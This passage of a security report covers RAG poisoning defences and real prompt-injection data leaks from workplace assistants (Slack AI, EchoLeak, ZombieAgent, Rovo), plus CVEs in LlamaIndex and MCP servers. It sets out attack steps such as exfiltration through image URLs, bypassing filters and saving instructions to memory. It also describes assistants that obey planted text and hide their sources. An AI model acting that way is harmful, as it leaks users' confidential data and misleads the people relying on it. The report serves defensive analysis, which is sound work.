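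In tests on a collection of scientific abstracts, the screen cut the share of planted pages that reached the top ten from 94.1% to 15.8% with keyword search, and by similar proportions with two other retrieval methods. It had little effect on legitimate results. Ranking quality fell by at most 0.0018 on a standard 0-to-1 measure, and the screen withheld about 0.6% of legitimate results, slightly more than the researchers' 0.5% target.

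Combining the signals seems to matter. Screening only for search manipulation kept out about as many planted pages as the full screen, but the ranking measure fell by 0.11. Screening only for instructions had little effect on legitimate results but let through 42% of the planted pages. Instructions worded like ordinary questions were the hardest to detect, and in one test half of them got past the full screen.

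Zhou and colleagues warn that the average of 0.6% could hide a serious problem for a particular source. The shop's handbook consists largely of instructions, so a screen of this kind might repeatedly withhold it, even with a low overall error rate. The shop should check which documents the screen removes as well as how many.

SearchInject's protection against real attackers is also uncertain. The planted pages followed four patterns from the screen's training data, and nobody adapted them to get past it. The researchers did not test a modern embedding model. In a follow-up with 104 planted pages, there was no confirmed case of either of the two small models following the planted instructions, even without the screen. The experiment therefore shows that fewer planted pages reached the model, but it cannot show that fewer attacks succeeded.

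### Answering from each passage separately

If the model reads all the passages together, one planted passage can affect how it treats the others. *Certifiably Robust RAG against Retrieval Corruption* (Xiang, Wu and colleagues, 2024) introduces RobustRAG, which prevents this by dividing the retrieved passages into groups and having the model answer from each group without seeing the rest. In one version, the system then counts how many answers contain each keyword and keeps the common ones. The model writes the final reply from those keywords alone.

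If nine of ten passages support "14 days" and a planted one supports "60 days", the planted passage gets only one vote, no matter what the attacker writes in it. This limit allowed Xiang and colleagues to prove that, for some questions, the answer would stay correct whatever the planted passage contained. They proved this for 38% of questions in RealtimeQA, a set of questions about the news. Without an attack, their method answered 71% of the questions correctly, compared with 69% for ordinary RAG. In practical tests, PoisonedRAG and planted instructions succeeded about 10% of the time, down from over 90%.

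The method works only when useful honest passages outnumber planted ones. CamoDocs planted ten documents per question, so this condition failed and RobustRAG did poorly in the table above. The condition may be even harder to meet in a private collection. Wikipedia may mention a fact on many pages, but the shop's handbook probably gives the laptop rule only once. One planted chunk would then tie with the honest one, and two would outnumber it.

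Separate reading also makes it harder to combine evidence. Zhang and colleagues had the model answer from each document separately and took a majority vote. This reduced InceptionRAG's success because the model never saw the two halves of the falsehood together, but it also markedly lowered accuracy on HotpotQA. The customer with the custom-built laptop would have the same problem, since the rule and its exception are in different chunks.

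### Checking where a document came from

A provenance check filters documents by origin instead of wording. In He's building-regulations experiment, the retriever discarded chunks from any document that was not in a register of official documents and their hashes. This caused no measurable loss of accuracy on honest questions in the main setup, but accuracy fell by 32 percentage points in a variant that differed in another part of the system.

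He also tested a check that compared each sentence of a finished answer with the source it cited. Every setup with this check refused 69% to 80% of questions under attack, and the check reduced accuracy on honest questions by up to 74 points. A system can therefore have a low attack success rate just because it refuses to answer. He argues that researchers should always report refusals and accuracy on honest questions alongside the attack success rate.

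A provenance check rejects both forged amendments and genuine ones that nobody has registered yet, because it doesn't examine their content. Rejected text can also still reach the model. LightRAG, the system He used, stores chunks of the documents and also builds a graph of facts from them. The filter blocked the chunks of an unregistered amendment, but in 14 of 16 measurable cases its wording still reached the model through descriptions in the graph, which carried no record of their source. Planted text reached the model the same way. Any index that stores summaries of its documents could have this problem, so He recommends checking documents before indexing them.

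If the shop kept such a register, someone would have to approve each new edition of the handbook, and until they did, the assistant would keep quoting the old returns period.

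## Data leaks from workplace assistants since 2024

Most poisoning attacks change an answer, and at worst the shop's customer gets the wrong returns period. Planted text can do more harm when the assistant also reads confidential material. *EchoLeak* (Reddy and Gujral, 2025) reports that more than 10,000 businesses had adopted Microsoft 365 Copilot by mid-2024. Copilot draws on an employee's mailbox, stored files, internal websites and chat history to answer a single question.

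Before such assistants, a stranger's email and a confidential contract stayed in separate programs, and only a person could move information between them. Suppose the electronics shop gives its staff an assistant that searches the support mailbox, the shared drive and the staff chat. An employee asks about a supplier, and the search returns the supplier's contract along with an email from someone pretending to work there. Both texts enter the same prompt, so instructions in the email can affect what the model does with the contract.

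### Three conditions for a leak

Willison (2025), in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, named three conditions that together let an attacker steal data through an assistant:

- The assistant has access to private data.
- It reads untrusted content, meaning any text or image that an attacker could control.
- It has a way to send data out.

The third condition is easy to overlook because an assistant can meet it without being able to send email. A web address can carry the data, as in the ChatGPT plugin attack of 2023. If the model writes a secret into a link and the user clicks it, the site's owner gets the secret. Putting the secret in an image's address is worse, since a browser usually loads images without a click.

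A leak is possible when all three conditions are met, but the system must also retrieve the planted text and the model must follow its instructions. Removing any one condition prevents the theft, though a planted email could still make the assistant give a false answer.

Willison listed 17 reports of such attacks on products from April 2023 to June 2025. Vendors fixed almost all of the flaws promptly, usually by blocking the route through which data could leave. This leaves the model as likely to follow planted instructions as before, and it works only until someone finds another route.

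### Slack AI, August 2024

Slack AI answers questions using a company's Slack messages. It searches the private channels the user belongs to and all public channels, including those the user has never joined. PromptArmor, a firm that tests AI products for security flaws, showed in *Data Exfiltration from Slack AI via Indirect Prompt Injection* how one member of a workspace could steal data from another member's private channel.

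In the demonstration, an employee had saved an API key, a credential that lets a program use a service, in a private channel. The attacker created a public channel with no other members and posted an instruction there. When the employee asked Slack AI for the key, the search returned both messages. The model followed the instruction and replied with a false error message and a link to log in again, and the link's URL contained the key. Clicking the link would send the key to the attacker.

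All three conditions held, although the untrusted content came from inside the company's workspace. The employee had little chance of noticing the attack because Slack AI cited only the private channel as its source, and the attacker's message did not appear on the first page of search results. In a second demonstration, Slack AI did cite the attacker's channel, so its citations were inconsistent.

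PromptArmor reported the problem on August 14, 2024. Five days later, Slack replied that the evidence was insufficient and that searching public channels was intended behaviour. Public search was indeed intended, but that did not address the problem, because letting every member read a public message does not give its author the right to decide what Slack AI does with someone else's private messages.

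PromptArmor published its findings on August 20, and Slack (2024) deployed a patch the same day. Slack said the attack was possible only "under very limited and specific circumstances", for someone who already had an account in the workspace. But on August 14 Slack AI had also begun reading uploaded files. PromptArmor thought it highly likely, though it had not tested this, that an employee could bring in planted text by uploading a PDF from outside. The attacker would then not need an account. Slack did not explain what the patch changed, so outsiders cannot tell whether it would stop a variant of the attack.

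### EchoLeak in Microsoft 365 Copilot, 2025

The Slack attack required the user to click a link, as did an earlier attack on Copilot. *Trust No AI* (2024) describes the Copilot flaw, from February 2024, in which a phishing email made Copilot search the user's inbox and hide what it found as invisible characters in a link. Microsoft fixed the flaw that July.

In January 2025, researchers at Aim Labs, part of a security company, found EchoLeak (CVE-2025-32711), a vulnerability that could be exploited without the victim clicking anything. *Breaking down ‘EchoLeak’, the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability* (Ravia, 2025) gives their account. The attacker only had to send an employee one email, and the attack then got past several safeguards in turn.

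1. Microsoft used a classifier to block planted instructions. The email was worded as a request to the employee and never mentioned AI, so the classifier let it through.
2. Copilot had to retrieve the email. The researchers made it long and repeated the instructions under headings on different staff matters, such as onboarding and leave. If Copilot split the email into chunks, each chunk would match different questions.
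3. When the employee asked Copilot about one of these topics, the email entered the prompt beside internal material. The model picked out the most sensitive information and wrote it into the address of an image.
4. Copilot normally removed outside links and images from its answers, but its filter did not recognise a less common way of writing them.
5. The employee's browser tried to load the image. A security rule allowed images only from approved sites, but one of these was a Microsoft Teams service that would fetch other addresses on request. The service passed the secret on to the attacker's server.

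"Zero-click" here means the employee did not have to click on anything or open the email. The attack still required them to ask Copilot a question that brought up the planted text. Copilot left the email out of its cited sources because the email contained an instruction not to mention it.

EchoLeak was new because the employee neither clicked a link nor pointed the assistant to the attacker's text. Reddy and Gujral call it the first known case of prompt injection being used to steal data from a working product, but that claim is too broad because the ChatGPT plugin attack of 2023 and the Slack case came earlier. Willison (2025) described EchoLeak as an extended version of attacks already seen in a dozen products.

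*Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) reports that Microsoft scored the flaw's severity at 9.3 out of 10 (critical), while the US government's vulnerability database scored it at 7.5 (high).

Microsoft deployed a fix on its own servers in May 2025, before the public disclosure on June 11. According to Reddy and Gujral, later changes to Copilot included removing such links and images from incoming outside content. Microsoft also reportedly added options to sometimes keep outside messages out of Copilot's prompt. Keeping out untrusted content is a stronger protection than blocking the routes through which data could leak, but it would make Copilot much less useful to a shop, where many of the staff's questions are about emails from customers.

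There is no sign that EchoLeak works again, but other leaks from Copilot followed. In June 2026 the security company Varonis disclosed SearchLeak (CVE-2026-42824). The Next Web's *A single click on a Microsoft link could have drained your inbox* reports that the attack combined three flaws in Copilot's enterprise search and used a malicious link to a genuine Microsoft address. Taler's *SearchLeak* (2026) lists login codes, emails and meeting details among the data at risk. OECD's *Microsoft Copilot Vulnerability Exposed Sensitive Data via AI Prompt Injection* (2026) records another flaw found by Varonis, which also involved a crafted link and which Microsoft patched in August. Both attacks began with a link, whereas EchoLeak began with an email in the mailbox, so the EchoLeak fix may have worked without solving the wider problem.

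### ZombieAgent in ChatGPT, December 2025

ChatGPT had a similar leak in 2025, called ShadowLeak. It affected Deep Research, a mode in which ChatGPT carries out a long search, when the user had connected Gmail. Hidden text in an email contained instructions to find sensitive messages and open a web address containing them. The request came from OpenAI's servers, not the user's computer, so a company's own monitoring might not have detected it. OpenAI fixed the flaw in early August.

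By December, the security company Radware had found another set of attacks, named ZombieAgent, that worked through ChatGPT's connectors, which OpenAI now calls apps. TechRadar's *This 'ZombieAgent' zero click vulnerability allows for silent account takeover* explains that a stranger could email the user instructions in white or zero-size text. If the user asked ChatGPT to read the email, the model could follow the instructions without asking for consent. It could reach any source the user had connected, such as a mailbox or cloud storage.

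Radware described four variants. In the first, ChatGPT sent data out before the user had seen the email's content. In the second, the instructions arrived in a file the user uploaded. The third saved instructions in ChatGPT's memory, where they could affect later conversations. The fourth used the victim's mailbox to spread the planted text to other people. Greshake and colleagues had shown the last two in mock applications in 2023, before Radware reported them in a major commercial product.

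The three conditions explain the first two variants well, but not all the harm from the third. Instructions saved in memory can distort later answers even if no data leaks. The model may also read the instructions again long after the user has deleted the email, so a single exposure to untrusted content can become a lasting one.

Radware said that OpenAI fixed the problem on December 16, 2025, without giving details. OpenAI may have blocked the routes through which data leaked, restricted what connected content can write to memory, or done both. These fixes would protect users in different ways, and users cannot tell which they received.

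### Atlassian Rovo, 2026

Atlassian makes Jira, which companies use to track tasks and support requests, and Confluence, where staff write shared pages. Its assistant, Rovo, searches both. Companies can also link it to more than 50 other platforms, including Slack, Google Workspace and Microsoft 365, according to Varonis' *RovoBlast* (2026). In August 2026, two security firms published separate ways to steal data through Rovo.

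PromptArmor's *Atlassian Rovo Exfiltrates Data, Bypassing Controls* describes an attack that uses an uploaded document. A user uploads a guide to organising tasks that they found online, unaware that it contains hidden instructions, and asks Rovo to organise their Jira tickets. Rovo searches Jira and Confluence as asked, adds what it finds to an address on the attacker's website, and opens that address without asking for approval. If the user returns to the chat later, they see the suggested ticket changes but no sign of the theft.

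The planted text could also come from a support ticket or a connected service. PromptArmor calls the attack zero-click, but The Hacker News (2026) disputes the label because the victim must still expose Rovo to the text and make an ordinary request.

PromptArmor found that administrators could not stop Rovo from leaking data by turning off its web search, because the setting did not disable the separate tool that opens web addresses. Rovo did not check whether an address came from a search result or whether the model had composed it. The evidence for this finding comes only from PromptArmor's tests.

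Varonis put instructions for Atlassian's Rovo assistant in a link to Atlassian's own site. When a user clicked the link, Rovo opened with the attacker's message already in the chat and acted on it with the user's permissions. A browsing tool then sent the data out. SecurityWeek's *Critical One-Click Vulnerability in Atlassian’s Rovo AI Exposed Enterprise Data* reports demonstrations with Confluence pages, Jira tickets and SharePoint files containing personal data. Atlassian fixed the flaw on its servers on July 8, 2026, and the person who reported it confirmed the fix worked.

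Atlassian does not appear to have announced a fix for the document attack. PromptArmor reported the attack on May 23 and sent two reminders, but Rovo was still vulnerable when the firm published its findings on August 5. Atlassian told SecurityWeek that it was investing in "additional solutions" and advised customers to check that content comes from a trusted source. A company using Rovo in December 2026 should assume that the attack may still work.

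Atlassian's advice is hard to follow for support tickets, because they are meant to come from strangers. Willison (2025) had already discussed a demonstration in which an assistant connected through Atlassian's MCP server followed instructions in an outsider's ticket, using the permissions of the employee who had asked it for help.

Companies can limit the damage by restricting which apps and groups use Rovo and by disconnecting services they do not need. But The Hacker News reports that when several Jira products share a site, blocking Rovo in one leaves its search and chat available through the others.

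Varonis also concludes from SearchLeak that a company checking for the third condition, a way for its assistant to send data out, has to include the software that displays the answers. Copilot itself could not reach the internet, but data still got out through trusted services and the browser.

### An index that ignores who may read a file

All these attacks took data that the victim was allowed to see. An assistant can also leak data without an attacker, by showing people documents they are not allowed to open.

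Suppose the shop's administrator connects the staff assistant to the shared drive. The reader logs in with the administrator's account, which can open every file, and copies all the files into one index. The index stores the text of the payroll spreadsheet but not the rule that only two managers may open it. When a warehouse worker asks what a supervisor earns, the retriever finds the right chunk and the model gives the figure, even though every component has worked as its developer intended.

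Developers have three main ways to prevent this. They differ most in what happens after someone loses access to a file.

| Method | When a lost right takes effect | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Search the index, then check with the source which results this user may open | At the next question | Forbidden files can crowd out permitted ones |
| Copy access lists into the index and filter by them before searching | After the next update of the lists | The lists can be out of date |
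| Search the source live through the user's own account | At the next question | Search is only as good as the source's own |

The first method needs a large number of candidates. If the warehouse worker is allowed to open one chunk in ten, and permissions are unrelated to the topic, the top five results contain no permitted chunk 0.9⁵ ≈ 59% of the time. To find five permitted chunks, the system has to check about 50 on average. Each question therefore requires many requests to the drive, and a developer who saves the replies for speed brings back the problem of outdated rights.

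Copying the access lists avoids this, because the search considers only permitted chunks from the start. Microsoft's synced connectors work this way. But if the lists update once a day, someone who loses access just after an update can keep finding the file for almost 24 hours. An update process that compares only the text of files will miss the change, because removing a person's access does not alter the text. If the lists name groups, the system also has to track group membership separately, because no file changes when an employee leaves the "Managers" group.

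In live search, which Microsoft's federated connectors use, the source system controls who can see each document. This protects the payroll file only if the connector signs in as the person asking. If every request goes through the administrator's account, the warehouse worker gets the administrator's results, as with the shared index.

None of the three methods removes text that has already been copied from the source. An employee who loses access to a contract may still find its terms in an old conversation or in the assistant's memory. Summaries also contain information from their sources, so an indexed summary of a whole drive, including the payroll file, should be open only to people allowed to read everything it was based on.

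Permissions can also be copied accurately and still give too many people access. Someone may have mistakenly shared the payroll file with the entire company years ago. That did little harm while nobody knew where to look, but an assistant can find the file when someone asks a simple question about salaries. The shop should test the assistant with several accounts before launch to check that each one finds all the files it should and no others.

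### Why correct permissions do not stop injection

Suppose the shop has set all of this up correctly, and the finance manager asks the assistant to summarise the morning's email. One message contains instructions to find the payroll file and put its contents in a web address. The assistant searches with the manager's rights. The access check compares the manager's account with the file's list of permitted users, so it allows the search regardless of who wrote the instruction.

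This is the same confused deputy problem that appeared with ChatGPT's plugins, but here the assistant can reach a whole organisation's files. The Hacker News notes that the Rovo attacks did not bypass Atlassian's permissions. They let permitted data leave without the user who had access choosing to send it. Ravia calls this kind of failure a "scope violation", in which text from outside the organisation makes the model use data from inside it. To prevent it, the system must track where an instruction came from as well as who is logged in, which a later section covers.

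Permissions limit how much an attacker can take. The same email sent to the warehouse worker would not expose the payroll file. Removing access that people no longer need therefore helps, but it helps least with senior staff and administrators, who need broad access for their work and through whom an attacker could take the most.

### Demonstrations, attempts and confirmed losses

Researchers have repeatedly shown that these leaks are possible. Since the Slack case, PromptArmor has published similar demonstrations against Notion AI, Superhuman and Anthropic's Claude Cowork, among others. The firms that find such flaws usually also sell protection against them, so they have a reason to stress the danger. But Slack, Microsoft, OpenAI and Atlassian released fixes, which shows that the vendors accepted most of the findings as real.

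A demonstration does not show how often an attack would succeed. PromptArmor and Ravia give no success rates, and Varonis says only that one click on its Rovo link was "usually enough". The researchers also knew what data to expect and could reword their instructions until the attack worked. A real attacker might get only one attempt before an employee became suspicious.

Hidden prompts also appear outside laboratory tests. Most of the real examples Murray collected were in CVs and academic preprints. They show that people hide prompts in documents for personal gain, but not that thieves use them to steal email.

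There is no confirmed theft from a customer in any of the main cases. The victims would have had little to notice, though.

| Case | What is known about real use | What the victim would have seen |
|---|---|---|
| Slack AI | Slack had no evidence of unauthorised access | An error message with a link |
| EchoLeak | Microsoft knew of no affected customers | An answer with what looked like a broken image |
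| ShadowLeak | No known victims | Possibly nothing, even in the company's own monitoring |
| ZombieAgent | No victims reported by TechRadar | In one variant, nothing before the data had left |
| Rovo, document attack | No real use reported by PromptArmor | Ordinary suggestions for Jira tickets |

These statements are not equally strong evidence. Microsoft runs Copilot's servers and had months before the disclosure to look for signs that EchoLeak had been exploited. Slack published its statement one day after its patch and limited it to what it knew "at this time". PromptArmor did not mention any victims, but this is weak evidence that there were none, because it cannot see other companies' use of Rovo.

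Another claim about Rovo is more serious but poorly supported. OffSeq's *Critical Cross-user and Cross-tenant compromise in Atlassian Rovo* (2026) summarises a September post by a Reddit user who claimed to have reached other customers' Rovo sessions and run code in them. That would be a failure to keep customers separate, which correct permissions within one company could not prevent. OffSeq's summary is machine-generated, and Atlassian does not appear to have confirmed the claim.

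The number of real thefts is therefore unknown, and the lack of confirmed victims is only weak evidence that there have been few. A company can look for signs of theft in its own logs, as Varonis recommends, but the assistant acts under the employee's name, and a theft can resemble normal research. The most useful record would list every web address the assistant opened or displayed and the documents it had read just before.

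## Security flaws in connector code, from library packages to live servers

Most of the leaks from workplace assistants began with text that led a model to misuse its access. A connector can also have security bugs, like any other program. The reader that indexes the electronics shop's drive runs on a computer that holds other files, and it needs credentials for the drive and for the database that stores the chunks. If a crafted file or web page triggers a bug in the reader, an attacker may gain some of this access without influencing a model.

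### Four causes of flaws in LlamaIndex

The site Radical Notion counts 29 CVEs for LlamaIndex since 2023. In many of them, the code reads files it should not, fails on crafted input, builds database commands from untrusted text, or runs what a model has written.

Obsidian, a note-taking program, stores notes as files in an ordinary folder. If the shop's repair staff use it, LlamaIndex's ObsidianReader can load their notes. The reader had checks to keep it inside the notes folder, but they did not detect hard links, according to *PYSEC-2025-252* (2025), an entry in OSV, a public database of open-source flaws. A hard link is a second name for an existing file. Someone who could write to the notes folder could add a hard link to a system file, and the reader would load that file's contents as a note. The assistant might then quote them to anyone who asked.

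This flaw is CVE-2025-6210. An earlier flaw in the same reader involved symbolic links, which store the location of another file. A program can follow a symbolic link and check whether it leads outside the folder, but a hard link doesn't store another location, so the same check doesn't detect it. The attacker needs access to the machine where the reader runs, so the flaw matters mainly on shared computers.

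OSV lists 0.12.27 as a version with the flaw and 0.5.2 as the version that fixes it. The second number probably refers to the reader's own package, and the Docugami reader's entry (CVE-2025-6211) has a similar mix-up. But OSV applies the number to the main package, so a scanner that relies on this entry would treat 0.12.27 as safe.

Crafted input can also crash a reader. KnowledgeBaseWebReader loads a help-centre website by collecting links to its articles, with a function that calls itself as it follows them. According to GitLab's *Advisories for Pypi/Llama-Index package*, the code did not properly apply the setting for how many levels deep to go. A site with an endless chain of links could therefore push Python past its limit on nested calls and crash the program (CVE-2025-1752). The attacker gets no data this way, but the shop's index stops updating until somebody notices the problem.

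GitLab's *Advisories for Pypi/Llama-Index-Core package* describes a simpler mistake in the built-in folder reader. A developer could limit how many files to load, but the reader applied the limit only after reading every file into memory. LlamaIndex fixed this in version 0.12.41.

Databases can keep commands separate from data, as mentioned earlier, but only if the program uses that feature. Several of LlamaIndex's vector store integrations allowed SQL injection, in which text supplied as data becomes part of a command in SQL, the language most databases use. This typically happens when a program pastes the text into a command between quotation marks. If the text contains a quotation mark, the database can read what follows as part of the command.

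An attacker could use this flaw, CVE-2025-1793, to read and write data, possibly including other users' data. If the shop keeps all its chunks in one table and relies on a metadata filter to separate staff documents from public ones, an injected command could bypass the filter. The library's bug-bounty programme paid the finder $3,000 for reporting the flaw, the largest payment in the programme's public record, huntr's *run-llama / llama_index*.

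Running a model's output is even more dangerous, because an attacker can then take over a computer by planting text in a document. LlamaIndex's Evaporate component extracts fields such as prices from documents. It gives a model sample text, asks for a Python function that finds the field, and runs that function on every document. *Exec on untrusted LLM output leading to arbitrary code execution*, a 2024 advisory from the security company HiddenLayer, shows that a hidden instruction on a web page could make the model return the attacker's code instead. Evaporate ran that code unchecked, with all the program's permissions. A comment in the source code already mentioned "definitely security holes with this approach".

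CVE-2024-12911 has the same cause but involves database commands. It affected JSONalyze, a component that has a model write SQL to answer questions about structured data. A planted instruction could change the SQL so that it created files on the computer or disrupted the service, according to OSV's *PYSEC-2026-1555* (2026).

| Component | Affected version | Fixed version |
|---|---|---|
| ObsidianReader (CVE-2025-6210) | 0.12.27 | 0.5.2, probably of the reader package |
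| KnowledgeBaseWebReader (CVE-2025-1752) | 0.12.15 | None given by GitLab |
| Several vector stores (CVE-2025-1793) | 0.12.21 | None given by GitLab |
| JSONalyze (CVE-2024-12911) | Up to 0.12.2 | 0.12.3 |
| Evaporate (HiddenLayer's advisory) | 0.7.9 and later | None; LlamaIndex excludes it from its policy |

None of the 29 CVEs is in the US government's catalogue of flaws that attackers are known to have used, although Radical Notion lists a public exploit for 26 of them. Their absence is weak evidence that attackers haven't used them, because a firm whose private assistant crashed or leaked data might never trace the cause to a library.

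### What LlamaIndex leaves to its users

On the day of the report, LlamaIndex replied to HiddenLayer that its security policy exempts Evaporate, because that component obviously runs code, and the experimental package, because its documentation carries warnings. A developer who reads the documentation can accept that risk knowingly, but the shop's manager can't, because the manager sees only an assistant that extracts prices.

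AddSearch's *Security Policy* is a copy of LlamaIndex's rules as they stood by March 2025. Bounties cover the core library and most integrations, but not experimental code or the community tools that let agents act in outside services. Those tools hold some of the most powerful credentials, so a firm that uses them has to review their code itself or pay someone to do so.

Readers fall within these rules, yet many reports about hostile input files have received neither a CVE nor a payment. In early June 2025 the programme paid $1,500 for a flaw in which a small XML file expands until it exhausts the computer's resources (CVE-2025-3225). It paid nothing for more than 30 other reports, dated June 22, about file access in several readers, SQL injection in further vector stores and crashes caused by crafted XML. All are labelled "informative" or "duplicate". A December 2025 report about a compressed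 document that fills the computer's memory was also labelled "informative". The programme has not excluded such flaws altogether, since it paid $750 for a crash in the JSON reader in August 2025.

A report marked "Informative" is not necessarily wrong, so a reader with no CVEs may still be unsafe with files from strangers, which the shop receives every day as email attachments. The best protection is to limit what a flaw can reach. The reader can run under an account that can open only the folder it indexes, with caps on memory and time. If a model writes SQL, the database account should be able to read only the tables that the questions need. GitLab's list includes an old text-to-SQL flaw that let users delete a table by asking in plain English. A read-only account would have blocked that request however the user worded it.

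### How MCP connects a model to a live source

Under MCP, a live connection has three parts. The host is the assistant's application, and HashiCorp's *Security model for Vault MCP server* gives Claude Desktop as an example. The host runs a client for each connection. The server is the program at the other end, which can search a mailbox or query a database.

Suppose an employee asks the shop's assistant whether a customer's laptop has arrived.

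1. The client asks the mail server's MCP program for its tool list. The list gives each tool's name, a description in plain language and the arguments it accepts.
2. The host puts this list in the model's prompt with the employee's question.
3. The model replies with a tool call, such as a mail search for the order number. It has no connection to the mailbox and only writes the request.
4. The client sends the call to the server, which runs the search with the credentials it holds.
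5. The server returns a result, and the host adds it to the prompt so that the model can answer or call another tool.

In the third step, the model reads the prompt and chooses the arguments. If the prompt includes an email with a planted instruction, that instruction can influence the arguments the server receives in the fourth step, so the server has to treat each one as untrusted input.

A remote server runs on its operator's computers and communicates over the web, while a local server runs on the user's machine. The client starts the local server as a separate process and exchanges messages with it through standard input and output, the text channels that an operating system gives each program. The Model Context Protocol (MCP) calls this "stdio", and its *Security Best Practices* warns that local servers run with the same privileges as the client. On an employee's laptop, a local server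 can therefore usually access everything the employee can open.

### Flaws in Anthropic's own Git server

Anthropic maintains an MCP server for Git, the standard program for tracking changes to code. The user can name one repository (a project folder that Git tracks) when setting up the server. But Cyata's *How We Found Code Execution in Anthropic’s Official Git MCP Server* shows that the server used the folder named in a tool call without checking it against this setting (CVE-2025-68145).

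Another tool could turn any folder into a repository (CVE-2025-68143). Together, the two flaws let a planted instruction bring the login keys in a folder into the model's prompt. This supplied the private data that the leaks in the previous section relied on, but did not by itself send the keys to the attacker.

The third flaw, CVE-2025-68144, was in the tool that compares versions of files. The server passed an argument unchecked to Git's command line, and Git treats any argument that begins with a dash as an option. One option writes the comparison to a file, so an attacker could overwrite any file the user could change, usually leaving it empty. The fix rejects arguments that begin with a dash and checks that any other argument names a real version, according to *CVE-2025-68144* (2025), a record from INCIBE, Spain's national cybersecurity institute.

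Cyata also ran code on the user's machine by combining the Git server with Anthropic's server for reading and writing files. Git can run commands specified in a repository's configuration. The file server could write those commands into the configuration, and the Git server could then trigger them. As with the ChatGPT plugins of 2023, reviewing each connector separately would not have revealed the danger of combining them.

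Cyata first reported the missing folder check on June 24, 2025, and Anthropic's programme marked it as informative the next day. Anthropic reopened the case after a second report that included the overwriting flaw and code execution, and the fix followed on December 17. INCIBE gives 2025.12.17 as the first safe version for the overwriting flaw, while Cyata and The Hacker News (2026) give 2025.12.18, which is the safer choice. The overwriting flaw has a severity score of 8.1 out of 10 on version 3 of the standard scale and 6.4 on version 4.

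Model Context Protocol's *Security Policy* describes these example servers as educational, not ready for production, and ineligible for bounties. The policy resembles LlamaIndex's exemption for experimental code, but the Git server was a working product that users could install with a few lines of configuration. Cyata's attack needed no unusual settings. People also copy examples, so a missing check in an official one can spread to servers that Anthropic has never seen.

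### Databases and internal networks behind the server

Akamai, an internet infrastructure company, used an AI-supported tool to review about 300 official MCP servers. In 2026 the company described flaws in three of them, all in how the server handles requests to the database behind it.

The server for Apache Doris, an analytics database, checked each query before running it but did not check the database name sent with it. The server put that name in front of the query and checked only the first part of the combined text, so a crafted name could include a command that the check missed. The flaw affects versions up to 0.6, and Apache issued a patch on December 30, 2025.

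StarTree's server for Apache Pinot, another analytics database, accepted requests over the network without checking who sent them. It checked only that each query began with "SELECT", the SQL word for reading data. The flaw affects versions up to 1.1.0 and has the highest possible severity score, 10.0. StarTree has since added a login option, but Akamai says the weak query check is still in the code.

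Alibaba's server had a problem specific to retrieval. One of its tools embeds a question and returns the closest descriptions of the company's database tables. Anyone who could reach the server could use the tool without logging in and learn how the database was organised. Alibaba decided not to fix this, and Akamai lists all versions as affected.

Three servers out of 300 is 1%, but that is not an estimate of how many are vulnerable, because Akamai looked only at how servers deal with the systems behind them and an automated review can miss flaws. Akamai's view that the three represent a broader problem is plausible, but the review does not establish it.

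Syed Anas Mohiuddin, an independent researcher, provides better evidence of a repeated mistake. Five organisations fixed request forgery flaws in their MCP servers after hearing from Mohiuddin, according to *Google, JPMorgan and two governments fixed the same MCP flaw* (Stanciuc, 2026). They were Google, JPMorgan, the software company Weaviate, France's digital directorate and the Indonesian city of Tangerang.

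In request forgery, an attacker gets a server to fetch an address that the attacker could not reach directly. Suppose the shop's server has a tool for opening suppliers' web pages. The tool runs inside the shop's network, where the payroll system may accept any request from a computer on the same network. If a planted instruction makes the model call the tool with the payroll system's address, the tool fetches that page and returns it to the model.

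To solve this, the server has to check the numerical address it connects to, and check again at each redirect. A list of forbidden names is not enough, because an attacker can register a harmless-looking name that points to an internal address, or change where the name points between the check and the fetch. Google's database server had the flaw in versions 0.3.0 to 1.4.0 (CVE-2026-14540). The fix guards against names that change address after the check, and adds lists of allowed and blocked addresses.

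JPMorgan's server had two tools that fetched web pages. One checked the site against an approved list, but the other fetched any page, which shows how easily developers can leave one path unchecked. JPMorgan had adapted the code from an Amazon project that never fetched an address supplied by the caller, so it introduced the flaw when it added that feature.

In May 2026 Mohiuddin had predicted that teams that shared no code or owner would make this mistake. The five fixes support the prediction, but Mohiuddin was looking specifically for this flaw, and nobody has reported how many servers avoided it. Request forgery is much older than MCP, and several reports in LlamaIndex's bounty record concern it in web page readers. MCP makes it easier to exploit because a model now often picks the address, and a stranger's text can influence the model.

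### The dispute over starting local servers

On April 15, 2026, the security company OX Security published *The Mother of All AI Supply Chains*, which makes the much broader accusation that MCP itself has a "critical, systemic" vulnerability in the way a client starts a local server.

To start an MCP server, the client needs a command, such as "run this file with Python". The developer passes the command to a function in MCP's official software development kits (SDKs), and the function runs any command it is given. If the command starts something other than an MCP server, the client reports an error only after the command has run. Anyone who can change the command can therefore run any program with the client's permissions.

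OX Security found several ways for outsiders to change MCP server configurations. LangFlow, a tool for building AI applications, let visitors configure MCP servers without logging in, and OX counted 915 copies on the public internet. Letta, a platform for agents, offered only remote connections on its settings page, but its servers also accepted a local command if someone altered the request. OX used this flaw to run commands on Letta's live systems. OX says it ran commands on six live platforms in total, made more than 30 reports to developers and obtained at least ten CVEs. Its published table has ten rows but repeats one CVE number, and it marks three of the ten products as patched.

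Anthropic rejected the main claim. flyingpenguin's *Ox Security Report*, a blog post that also promotes its author's security product, quotes the company as saying that "this design does represent a secure default". The maintainers of LangChain and FastMCP, two libraries that pass such commands on, gave similar answers. LangChain said application developers must check input from untrusted sources. According to ITPro's *AI agents using Anthropic MCP could be a vector for supply chain attacks*, Anthropic later updated its security policy to advise caution with stdio connections. OX replied that "developers are not security engineers" and that one change to the SDKs would protect everyone who builds on them.

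Anthropic is right that starting a program means running a command. Every major programming language has a function for this, and the function is not a vulnerability just because a careless developer can connect it to a public web form. A client also has to start a program to learn whether it is an MCP server, which weakens OX's complaint that the command runs before the check. LangFlow's mistake was letting strangers edit the settings. The Model Context Protocol project takes the same position in its policy and says that its stdio connection "is not a sandbox", meaning it does not confine the program it starts.

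But Anthropic's other argument, that the attack "requires explicit user permission for the file change" (in a statement quoted by ITPro), does not cover all of OX's cases. It applies to coding assistants that ask before editing their own settings, but not to LangFlow, where the server's owner was never asked. OX also reports that Windsurf, a coding tool, changed its MCP settings after reading planted text and ran the new command without further approval (CVE-2026-30615). OX calls this attack zero-click, although by its own account the victim first visits the attacker's website and copies a prompt from it.

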